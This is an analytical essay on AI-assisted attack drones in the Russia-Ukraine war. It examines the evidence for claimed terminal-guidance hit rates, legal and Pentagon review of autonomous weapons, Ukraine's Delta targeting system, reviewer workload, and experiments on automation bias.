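An FPV drone cannot use AI that runs in a data centre, as chatbots do, because it would have to send its video there and wait for an answer over the same radio link that the enemy is jamming. The software has to run on an onboard chip that is light, uses little power and is cheap enough to lose. The Fourth Law's early module, with camera and computer, cost around $50 to $100. A 10-inch drone with the company's later TFL-1 module sells for about $480.

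At 30 frames a second, such a chip has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, during which a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour moves about 74 centimetres. A large network would either take too long or need a computer that costs more than the rest of the drone.

Small models are partly a compromise, but they can also improve accuracy. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team, which analyses drone video, found that several small models, each for footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, were much more accurate than one model for everything. But each model suits only a narrow range of conditions. When Russian columns stopped driving freely along Ukrainian highways in 2022, models the team had trained on roadside cameras became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video.

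Jamming made armies want these functions in such numbers, though drones had always lost their links behind hills and buildings and pilots had always made mistakes. In *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024), soldiers describe losing the signal within a mile of flying, and one brigade lost all its video feeds when Russia attacked near Kharkiv in May 2024. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. CSIS found that Russian forces often protect a valuable vehicle with a small jammer that covers a few hundred metres around it, so a pilot could fly a drone for many kilometres and lose the link just before impact. If the software has locked onto the target by then, the drone can continue to it without the pilot.

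Terminal guidance helps only once the drone is close to its target. In 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia had put jammers along the front line, so drones lost contact soon after launch, well before anyone could choose a target. Some modules therefore have a cruise mode, which keeps the drone flying in the same direction, in case the link returns, and does not recognise or select targets.

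Fibre-optic drones are another answer to jamming, and they need no AI. The drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so radio interference does not affect them and the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, which reduces the payload and the flying time. Even so, ISW found that both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025 while they were having trouble with machine vision. Jamming therefore does not by itself force an army to give up human control of the last seconds.

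### How much better the drones hit

The best-known performance figures come from the CSIS study of March 2025. It reports that autonomous navigation, mainly software that flies the final approach, raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. It also reports that crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Training went from many hours of flying to a day at most.

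If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and one miss does not affect the next attempt, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. That is about 6.7 drones at 15 percent, the middle of the lower range, and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

The second result fits "one or two", but 6.7 is less than "eight or nine". A success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which is within the study's range, would give eight or nine. Crews may also have meant the number of drones to bring rather than the average needed per hit. If each drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting, eight drones give a 73 percent chance of at least one hit and nine give 77 percent, about the same as a single drone with guidance. The figures are therefore consistent with each other, though this doesn't show that they are true.

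If an ordinary drone costs $400 and guidance adds 20 percent to its price, the average cost of a hit also falls, from about $2,670 to $640. With savings that large, an army would have reason to buy the modules even if the real improvement were much smaller.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. CSIS reports in its summary that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, but going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold increase. Elsewhere in the study, CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. A 75 percent success rate is only about twice theirs.

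Other published figures look similar but come from different sources. Kirichenko quotes Max Makarchuk, AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator. The Fourth Law's founder, Azhnyuk, put the gain at two to three times in dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases…* (2025), and the company later gave a wider range.

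| Source | Without guidance software | With guidance software | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, main finding | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officers and companies |
| CSIS, front-line operators | 10–15% for most small FPV missions, 30–50% for skilled pilots | No figure | Interviews |
| Kirichenko, quoting Makarchuk | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for novices | About 80% | Projection |
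| Ukraine’s Arms Monitor, on TFL-1 | No figure | About 80%; success 2–4 times higher | Manufacturer's claims |

The three appearances of the number 80 are weak confirmation. Makarchuk was predicting what AI could do, and The Fourth Law sells the product. CSIS says that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on its figures, but they may have seen the same results or repeated a number already in circulation. The study gives no mission logs, number of flights or comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets. Its author had advised the Ukrainian government on defence and innovation, as Nover notes in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. That background probably helped with access, but it is also a reason to want outside confirmation.

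It is also unclear whether the success rate counts every AI drone launched or only those that get close enough to lock onto a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock, and 30 of these hit, the success rate is 75 percent from lock but only 30 percent from launch. An ordinary drone that crashes on the way counts as a failure, so counting AI drones only from lock would greatly exaggerate their benefit.

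In these figures, a "success" is a hit on whatever the operator chose, so the rate would be the same if one truck in ten had been carrying civilians. It measures how accurately the drone was steered to its target, not how often the crew or the recogniser picked the wrong one.

ISW's assessment of 2 June 2025 is much less favourable, and found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. He said guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly further, but crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. ISW relied on public statements, press reports and combat footage, so its assessment is not a measurement either, and the harshest judgement in it comes from one unnamed manufacturer.

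Both accounts could be right, because CSIS was describing how well the functions worked for the few units that had them, while ISW was asking whether the functions had changed the war. The manufacturer's complaint also fits the imagined unit above, in which most drones never get as far as locking onto a target. I find it plausible that guidance software helps a great deal in the last few hundred metres, but much less plausible that three out of four launches end in a hit.

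### What changed by the end of 2026

At least two of these functions, tracking and terminal guidance, are now used at scale. In Russia, the clearest case is the Molniya drone. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions as standard. Russian sources counted about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the Lancet. The simplest Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, while common estimates put the Lancet at around $50,000. So the AI function that spread furthest was one of the simplest, and an operator still had to choose the target.

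That may be changing. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about drone autonomy, reports that an examination of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its target itself with an AI system. If so, at least one Molniya had a function that, according to Bondar's April study, the type lacked.

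Russia has also added cameras and software to its long-range drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian account, dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system to 19 June 2025. It says that the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, finds and strikes targets on its own. The radio control on the 2025 Shahed shows that new electronics can also increase human control, because nobody can see the target when a basic Shahed arrives.

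The Fourth Law said that more than 30 Ukrainian military formations were using TFL-1. In September 2025, the company and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, announced mass production of drones with the guidance built in. Azhnyuk, who sells these systems, expected most front-line drones to have similar ones within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

Some Ukrainian drones now combine all the steps after navigation. In March 2026, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade described one of them, the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software picks out a particular target, locks on and steers the drone into it. LB.ua reports that the drone can work with or without a pilot, but this does not establish who chose the target when no pilot was connected. The soldiers might have chosen it before launch, or they might have chosen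 only a type of target and an area.

Yet both armies kept investing in ways to keep the pilot connected. Ukrainian crews took up "motherships", larger drones that carry FPV drones closer to their targets, and a drone trainer described a constant contest over radio frequencies (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*). According to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russia extended the reach of its FPV drones by fitting Starlink satellite terminals to its drones in large numbers. When Ukraine and SpaceX moved to cut off Russian access, the loss disrupted Russian drone operations along the whole front (ISW, 26 February 2026). On 25 February, a Russian fibre-optic drone reached the outskirts of Kharkiv for the first time. If software had already replaced the pilot on most Russian drones, losing Starlink would have mattered much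 less.

Ukrainian statements from later in 2026 are consistent with this. In June, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them "the next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. In September, the news agency УНН wrote in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their route under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Camera navigation is also spreading beyond aircraft. On 2 December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tried an AI navigation system on a ground robot in combat. CSIS said Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled this use in early 2025.

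## Testing and legal review before use

Before a unit receives a drone with AI functions, lawyers should ask whether anyone could use it lawfully, and testers should measure how well it works and how it fails. The United States also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. These checks apply to a particular version of the weapon, but engineers can change what a drone recognises by loading a new model.

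### Legal review under Additional Protocol I

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops, so a government that imports drones cannot rely on the seller's review alone. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not, although American rules also require legal reviews.

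Each state chooses its own reviewers, usually defence ministry lawyers who take advice from engineers and doctors. They check the weapon against specific treaty bans and against general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can direct at a particular military target. They look at its normal or expected use, not at every way a soldier might misuse it.

A drone that homes in on a truck its operator has picked should pass the second test easily. Whether a drone that finds trucks itself passes depends on how often the software is wrong and what else is on the road, so the lawyers need test results. They may also approve the weapon with limits, such as using it only against vehicles in an area that civilians have left.

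If the reviewers find that every use would be unlawful, the state may not use the weapon. But no international body checks whether a state has done a review, and the protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether lawyers reviewed a weapon such as the Russian V2U, or what they concluded.

### Testing and senior review in the United States

The Department of Defense requires testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including drones whose operators pick every target. The armed service developing the weapon tests it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards and evaluates the results for programmes the office oversees.

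Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software.

Directive 3000.09 calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, which is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials must decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

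An autonomous weapon normally also has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

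Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research and engineering chief among the reviewers. The reviewers look for test results, a completed legal review and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the incoming data that could make the weapon fail. If the reviewers refuse approval, the department may not develop or field the weapon.

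Most AI-assisted drones would avoid this review, because the directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if the department does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Just Security points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Whether senior officials review such a weapon may therefore depend on an instruction to its crew.

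The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) lists among the directive's significant loopholes. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason and expected duration. The committees may still learn of a waiver only after troops have begun using the weapon.

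It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, six years after the review began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no project had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver.

More recent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon's general rules for AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. One project it examined was automatic target recognition. Another was a system to counter camouflage, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten offices surveyed said they had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes'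 *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378. The answers date from summer 2025, and not all the projects were weapons. Still, an office that has not identified a system's risks is unlikely to have tested for them.

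The department also has few people working on this. Its responsible AI office does not approve weapons, but it was supposed to build trust in AI systems through testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By comparison, CSIS put the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion.

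There is also pressure to move quickly. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 gave priority to adopting AI faster. A month earlier, GAO had made 13 recommendations on testing policy. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) presented them partly as a way to get weapons to troops sooner. Testing can become both faster and better if it starts earlier and uses more realistic data, but not if the time is saved by dropping difficult cases.

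### Faster approval in Ukraine

Ukraine approves AI modules separately from the drones that carry them to speed up procurement and deployment. According to CSIS, the authorities codify a module, registering it as a distinct component in line with NATO standards, and then take it into official service. They also issue guidelines for fitting and using it.

CSIS's summary of the process describes a growing demand that drones connect to the military's shared battlefield maps. A drone might therefore be held back because it cannot share data, even if its software reliably tells vans from troop carriers. The summary does not mention an error rate that would keep a module from being used.

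Since Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon at the time, the law also set no threshold at which a module would need stricter review. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Read literally, that prohibition would rule out terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly, so it must either be narrower than it sounds or go unenforced.

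A module that works well on one drone may do worse on another that has a different camera or usually flies at a different height. CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service. If five modules each fitted every type, there would be 2,000 combinations. Nobody could test all of these thoroughly, so testers would have to assume that results from a few types hold for the rest.

Ukraine has strong reasons to field modules quickly. Soldiers may die while they wait for a new module, and the one they already have may be worse. Use at the front also gives engineers quick feedback, but this is mostly about what a crew can see, such as a drone missing a tank, and a crew that destroys a van may never learn who was inside.

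### Why a high test score can mislead

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military. A recogniser finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 45 military vehicles and about 48 of the 950 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

These figures are invented. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise such a recogniser as "95 percent accurate", since it labels about 947 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score slightly higher, with 950 correct, but would never find a target.

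The share of flags that are correct depends on the proportion of vehicles that are military, *p*, and equals 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The table shows this share for the same software on different roads.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
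| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

A laboratory test may well resemble the first row, because engineers need plenty of military vehicles to measure how many the software finds. A supply road through a town may resemble the fourth. The software makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both places, but on the town road about five of every six vehicles it flags are civilian.

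An operator who checks each flag properly can stop a false one from leading to a strike. But on the town road, the operator would have to reject 50 false flags for every nine correct ones. If the weapon attacks whatever it flags, it could hit those 50 vehicles.

An approval should therefore name the places and conditions in which a unit may use the system. One of the most important conditions is the expected amount of civilian traffic. Using this recogniser may be reasonable in a strip along the front that civilians have left, but reckless on a road behind the front. Traffic can also change within a day, for instance when a curfew ends or people start to flee, so a commander needs a recent estimate as well as the map from the original review.

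Better software would help, but proving that it is good enough takes a lot of testing. Suppose a reviewer wants 95 percent of the flags on the town road to be correct. If the recogniser still found 90 percent of military vehicles, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000. To be 95 percent confident that it met this limit, testers would need to show it more than 6,000 independent civilian vehicles without one false flag. They would then need to repeat the test in other conditions, such as snow.

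### Weather, decoys and soldiers in civilian vans

The example assumed that the 90 and 5 percent rates stay the same, but they depend on the pictures used in the test. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told the news site Defense One about an experimental recogniser trained to find a single missile viewed at an angle. On images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its own confidence was around 90 percent. The experiment is old and Simpson gave few details. Newer networks may cope better with a change of angle, but a reviewer should ask for a test of this rather than assume it.

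Weather and terrain can cause similar problems. Snow can cover the edges that distinguish a truck, and a recogniser trained in open fields may do badly in a city, where walls can hide part of a vehicle. CSIS lists sensor failures in harsh weather and difficulty with camouflaged or fast-moving targets among the reasons Ukraine has moved gradually. Winter might cut the imaginary recogniser's detection rate to 60 percent and raise the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags to 15 percent. On the original road, it would then flag 30 military and about 143 civilian vehicles, so only 17 percent of its flags would be correct.

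An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of vehicle. Software with a 5 percent average may wrongly flag nearly every farm lorry of one kind and almost no cars. In a district where that lorry is common, the error rate would be far above 5 percent. Test results need to show errors by vehicle type and place.

An enemy will also try to cause errors, and the American directive lists decoys and other countermeasures among the causes of failure. A drone that attacks a plywood tank is wasted, and if the decoy is beside a house, the explosion can endanger the people inside. Engineers can retrain the software to ignore the decoy, but they then have to check that it still finds real tanks. The enemy can also change its decoys and camouflage, so a test from last month may already be out of date.

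When soldiers use civilian vehicles, better images cannot fully solve the problem of identifying which vehicles are military. Suppose 20 of the 50 military vehicles on the road are pickups, and another 200 pickups belong to civilians. A recogniser that flags 90 percent of pickups will flag 18 used by soldiers and 180 used by civilians. If engineers train it to ignore pickups, it will miss all 20 used by soldiers. A pickup's shape doesn't show how people are using it, though someone may learn this by watching it load at a depot.

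All these problems get worse when a system trained on data from one front is used elsewhere. Data from eastern Ukraine covers particular vehicles, seasons and camouflage habits. A buyer in the Sahel would face different trucks, bare ground and armed men in vehicles that herders also use. Combat experience in Ukraine is good evidence that the module works there, but the buyer would still need a local test that includes local civilian traffic.

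### When the software changes every week

A weapon can receive a new AI model days after it passes review. Small Wars Journal argues that military institutions were built to define, buy and then maintain hardware, not equipment whose abilities a software update can expand a week later. Without changing how a drone looks, an update might add vans to its list of targets or lower the confidence score at which the software draws a box around an object.

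Freezing the approved version would also be unsafe, because target-recognition software becomes less accurate as the enemy adapts. If engineers discover that the software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, the correction should not take a year.

The American directive tries to address both problems. After the first operational tests, testers must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. An autonomous weapon that has already passed the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the earlier approval. Legal reviews must cover modifications as well as purchases.

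But the directive doesn't say how large a "substantial" difference is. Many small updates could add up to a large one without any single update seeming to need review. If each weekly update multiplied the rate of false flags by 1.02, a rate of 5 percent would reach about 14 percent after a year. Testers can catch this only if they compare each new version with the one that passed the original review, not just with last week's.

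Proposals for repeated review differ in what they would examine. The yearly review that President Trump ordered covers the directive itself rather than each weapon. CSIS proposes systematic analysis after missions, and assessments of performance and risk as the military gives systems more autonomy. It also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets. Under that definition, a software update could require review even if nothing aboard the drones had changed. Small Wars Journal calls for international standards on testing and evaluation.

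I think the most practical approach is to match the review to the change. A correction that doesn't change the target list could go through an automatic test within hours, using a fixed set of pictures that includes many civilian vehicles. People, including lawyers, should review any new class of target, new region or new power to attack without approval. The approval could also expire after a set period, so that someone has to look at the accumulated changes.

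The fixed set of test pictures would need regular additions from recent missions, or engineers could tune the software just to pass the test. New pictures are easiest to collect when the drone sends video until impact. According to Small Wars Journal, drones that operate with little or no data link may leave no video or operator logs. Testers would then have the least new evidence about these drones, which are also the least supervised.

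## Approving a strike

A drone that has passed its tests and legal review can still hit the wrong truck, so someone has to decide on each strike based on the particular target, place and time. Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Armies divide the work in different ways, but a careful supervisor goes through six steps. Any of these steps can become a formality, and an inspector can often tell from the records when one has.

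### The six steps

Approval starts before anyone has seen a target, when a commander limits what the crew may attack, where and when. For the supply road in the earlier example, the order might allow attacks on military trucks along six kilometres of road between ten at night and four in the morning, while a curfew keeps most civilians at home. These limits provide much of civilians' protection, because the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends heavily on what traffic is on the road. The limits become a formality if the order covers the brigade's whole sector, runs until further notice and is copied each day from the last, because they no longer exclude anything.

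An army can also loosen its limits for all its units at once. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) reported that Ukraine had changed its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats, after Russian troops fought in civilian clothes and vehicles. Such a change affects thousands of later strikes, but nobody reconsiders it when deciding on each one.

The second step is to identify the target from more than one source. On a road where 50 in 1,000 vehicles were military, the recogniser in the testing example flagged 45 military vehicles and about 48 civilian ones. Suppose a second source, such as an observer near the depot, has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. It would also flag about 40 of those 45 military vehicles and 2 of the 48 civilian ones, so 94 percent of the vehicles flagged by both sources would be military. On the town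 road, where only 10 in 1,000 vehicles were military, the share would rise from 15 percent with one source to 77 percent with both, and almost one in four of the vehicles flagged by both would still be civilian.

This improvement depends on the sources being independent. A second analyst who looks at the same blurred video will tend to make the same mistake, and a map symbol drawn from that video adds no evidence. A strike record that lists two sources that both come from one camera is a sign that nobody did the second check.

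Then someone has to check the area around the target for civilians. A camera zoomed in on a truck gives a poor view of the yard beside it. The guidance software doesn't help, because it also locks onto civilian vehicles, as a Ukrainian soldier told AI Frontiers. A useful log entry records how long someone watched, how much of the surroundings they could see, and which buildings they could not see into. If the crew writes "no civilians seen" both after eight seconds of night video and after an hour of clear daylight, the entry doesn't show how thorough the check was.

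The fourth step is to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The supervisor needs an estimate of how many civilians the attack may kill or injure, and needs to know why this target is worth attacking now and whether a smaller charge or a ten-minute wait would reduce the harm. Identical estimates for very different places suggest that nobody assessed the harm for each strike. A fixed limit on civilian deaths for each class of target suggests the same if crews treat it as permission to attack. Such a limit can be a useful reason to stop a strike, but a strike that stays under it is not necessarily proportionate.

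Next, a specific person with the authority to refuse the strike has to see the results of the earlier steps and decide to order it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine, suggests treating approval rates near 100 percent under a heavy workload as a warning, and auditing how often people overrule the software. A high approval rate isn't conclusive, because good analysts may have already thrown out the bad proposals. A more direct test would be to insert flawed proposals into exercises and count how many the approvers catch, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

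The law gives approvers little guidance on how to treat advice from software. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that Australian doctrine has not settled what standard a soldier must meet when the recommendation comes from AI. Approvers may therefore not know how much checking the army will later expect them to have done.

Before launch, the crew should agree on what would make them abort the strike, who will watch for it, and the last moment they can still do so. Whether they can abort after the drone locks onto its target depends on the drone and its link to the crew. If nobody in the unit can say whose job it was to watch, or if months of logs contain no aborted strikes, the crew probably never had criteria for aborting that worked in practice.

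### How Delta and Avengers bring a target to a person

Ukraine handles much of the strike approval process in Delta, a defence ministry system that combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared digital map. A module called Vezha carries the live video, and software called Avengers searches it for vehicles and equipment. James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American mission that assists Ukraine, describes the procedure in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*.

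An operator has thirty video feeds on screen, chosen from a larger pool. Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them. The operator looks at it and classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown". The operator publishes the object to the map with its coordinates, the time, the image and a user name. A crew from another unit can attack it if the commander responsible for that area has already delegated the authority.

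Much of this helps supervision because the image stays attached to the symbol, the name shows who classified the vehicle, and the strike crew can ask that person over secure chat whether it has moved. In the American procedure Andreasen describes, by contrast, staff often retype a target from one system into another and can lose context each time.

But Delta also divides the six steps among people who may never speak to each other. The operator identifies the object but doesn't necessarily decide whether anyone should attack it. The commander delegates the authority before the object appears. The strike crew receives a map symbol that looks like confirmed information. Each could reasonably assume that another had checked for civilians. Andreasen, who wants the US Army to buy Delta, warns that an out-of-date position or a weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place even when the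 drone works perfectly.

New York Times reporters Méheut and Konovalova (2026) saw the system at work in an underground command post. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* describes green frames on the video for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. It mentions no colour for civilians. When a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees, a duty officer logged the position. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air, the first of which missed.

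An officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps said the time from a report of an enemy position to the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Part of the old delay was radio traffic that protected nobody, and the rest was time in which somebody could have noticed a mistake. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the reduction came from each.

Units also earn points for hits that Delta confirms, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, a page from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence that puts the monthly total of confirmed hits at 105,798 in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. Confirmation probably improves the records, since crews must show video. But in its description, the ministry mentions no credit for a crew that calls off a strike after looking closely and seeing a child.

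### The load on reviewers

The best-known figure for Avengers, 12,000 enemy targets a week, comes from *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, an undated page from the same ministry. It counts pieces of enemy equipment that the software detected in video from drones and fixed cameras, before anyone approved an attack on them. One truck that drives past three cameras may count three times, and the page does not give the number of false alarms.

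Twelve thousand detections a week come to about 71 an hour, day and night. Spending two minutes on each would take 400 hours, or ten people working 40-hour weeks. That would be enough only to confirm what was in the picture. Checking a second source, searching for civilians and estimating harm would take more time.

Ten people is a small number for an army, and even the 2026 workload would be manageable in theory. At 6,600 recorded drone strikes a day, spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take 1,100 hours a day, or about 190 people working 40-hour weeks. An army-wide staff shortage is therefore a weak reason to skip the review. Timing is the harder problem, because many alerts can arrive at once and a vehicle may drive away before its review is finished.

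Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per alert on average and so can handle 30 an hour. Alerts arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. In a simple queue model, if *a* alerts arrive per hour, the average time from alert to decision is 1/(30 − *a*) hours.

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from alert to decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
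| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

At 28 alerts an hour, the reviewer in theory has enough time for every alert but is on average half an hour late, and by then the truck has gone. The easy way to reduce the delay is to check each alert less carefully. At 20 seconds per alert, the same person could handle 180 an hour and the queue would disappear. A headquarters that measured only delays would conclude that the unit had improved, even though its reviews had become less careful.

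An army that wants real reviews has to staff for the busiest hours, even though reviewers will have little to do in the quiet ones. It also has to let some alerts expire. The Cipher Brief recommends capping how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given period.

What the software misses also affects reviewers. The ministry states in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the system detects 70 percent of enemy targets in the video it analyses, so it misses 30 percent. It processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. Delta carries more than 75,000 a day, or about 2.25 million a month, so the software examines less than 5 percent of Delta's streams, unless the ministry counts the two differently.

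War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, distinguishes misplaced trust in a suggestion from the problem of options the commander never sees because software has filtered them out. In the truck example, Avengers might correctly mark the truck but not the family walking behind it, because nobody trained the software to mark families. An operator who carefully checks every mark could still miss the family.

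### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers have found both in simulated military decisions, and the results depend a good deal on the task.

The largest of these experiments involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught participants to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human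 analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much. A crew that has had one afternoon's introduction to its software might also rely on it too much.

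Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so listening to someone else was often sensible. Those who had done badly in practice did change their answers more. The 23 percent figure therefore measures how much advice influenced people, but not how often it misled them.

A much more worrying result comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The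 robot said at the start that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

When a robot disagreed with their identification, participants reversed it in 58.3 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67.3 percent in an online one with 423. Because the robot's answers were random, following them reduced accuracy. Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 percent online. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and to 41.3 percent online, which is worse than chance.

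The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not imitate real military procedure. By design, participants also could not check anything, because the symbol had disappeared. The task is therefore a poor model of an analyst who has clear video and ten minutes to study it, but the results are a reasonable warning about decisions made from a few pixels and a label.

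Officers in training were less likely than civilians to follow the AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the aircraft test, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by eye. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference.

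The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right during practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, although the adjusted estimate accounts for this.

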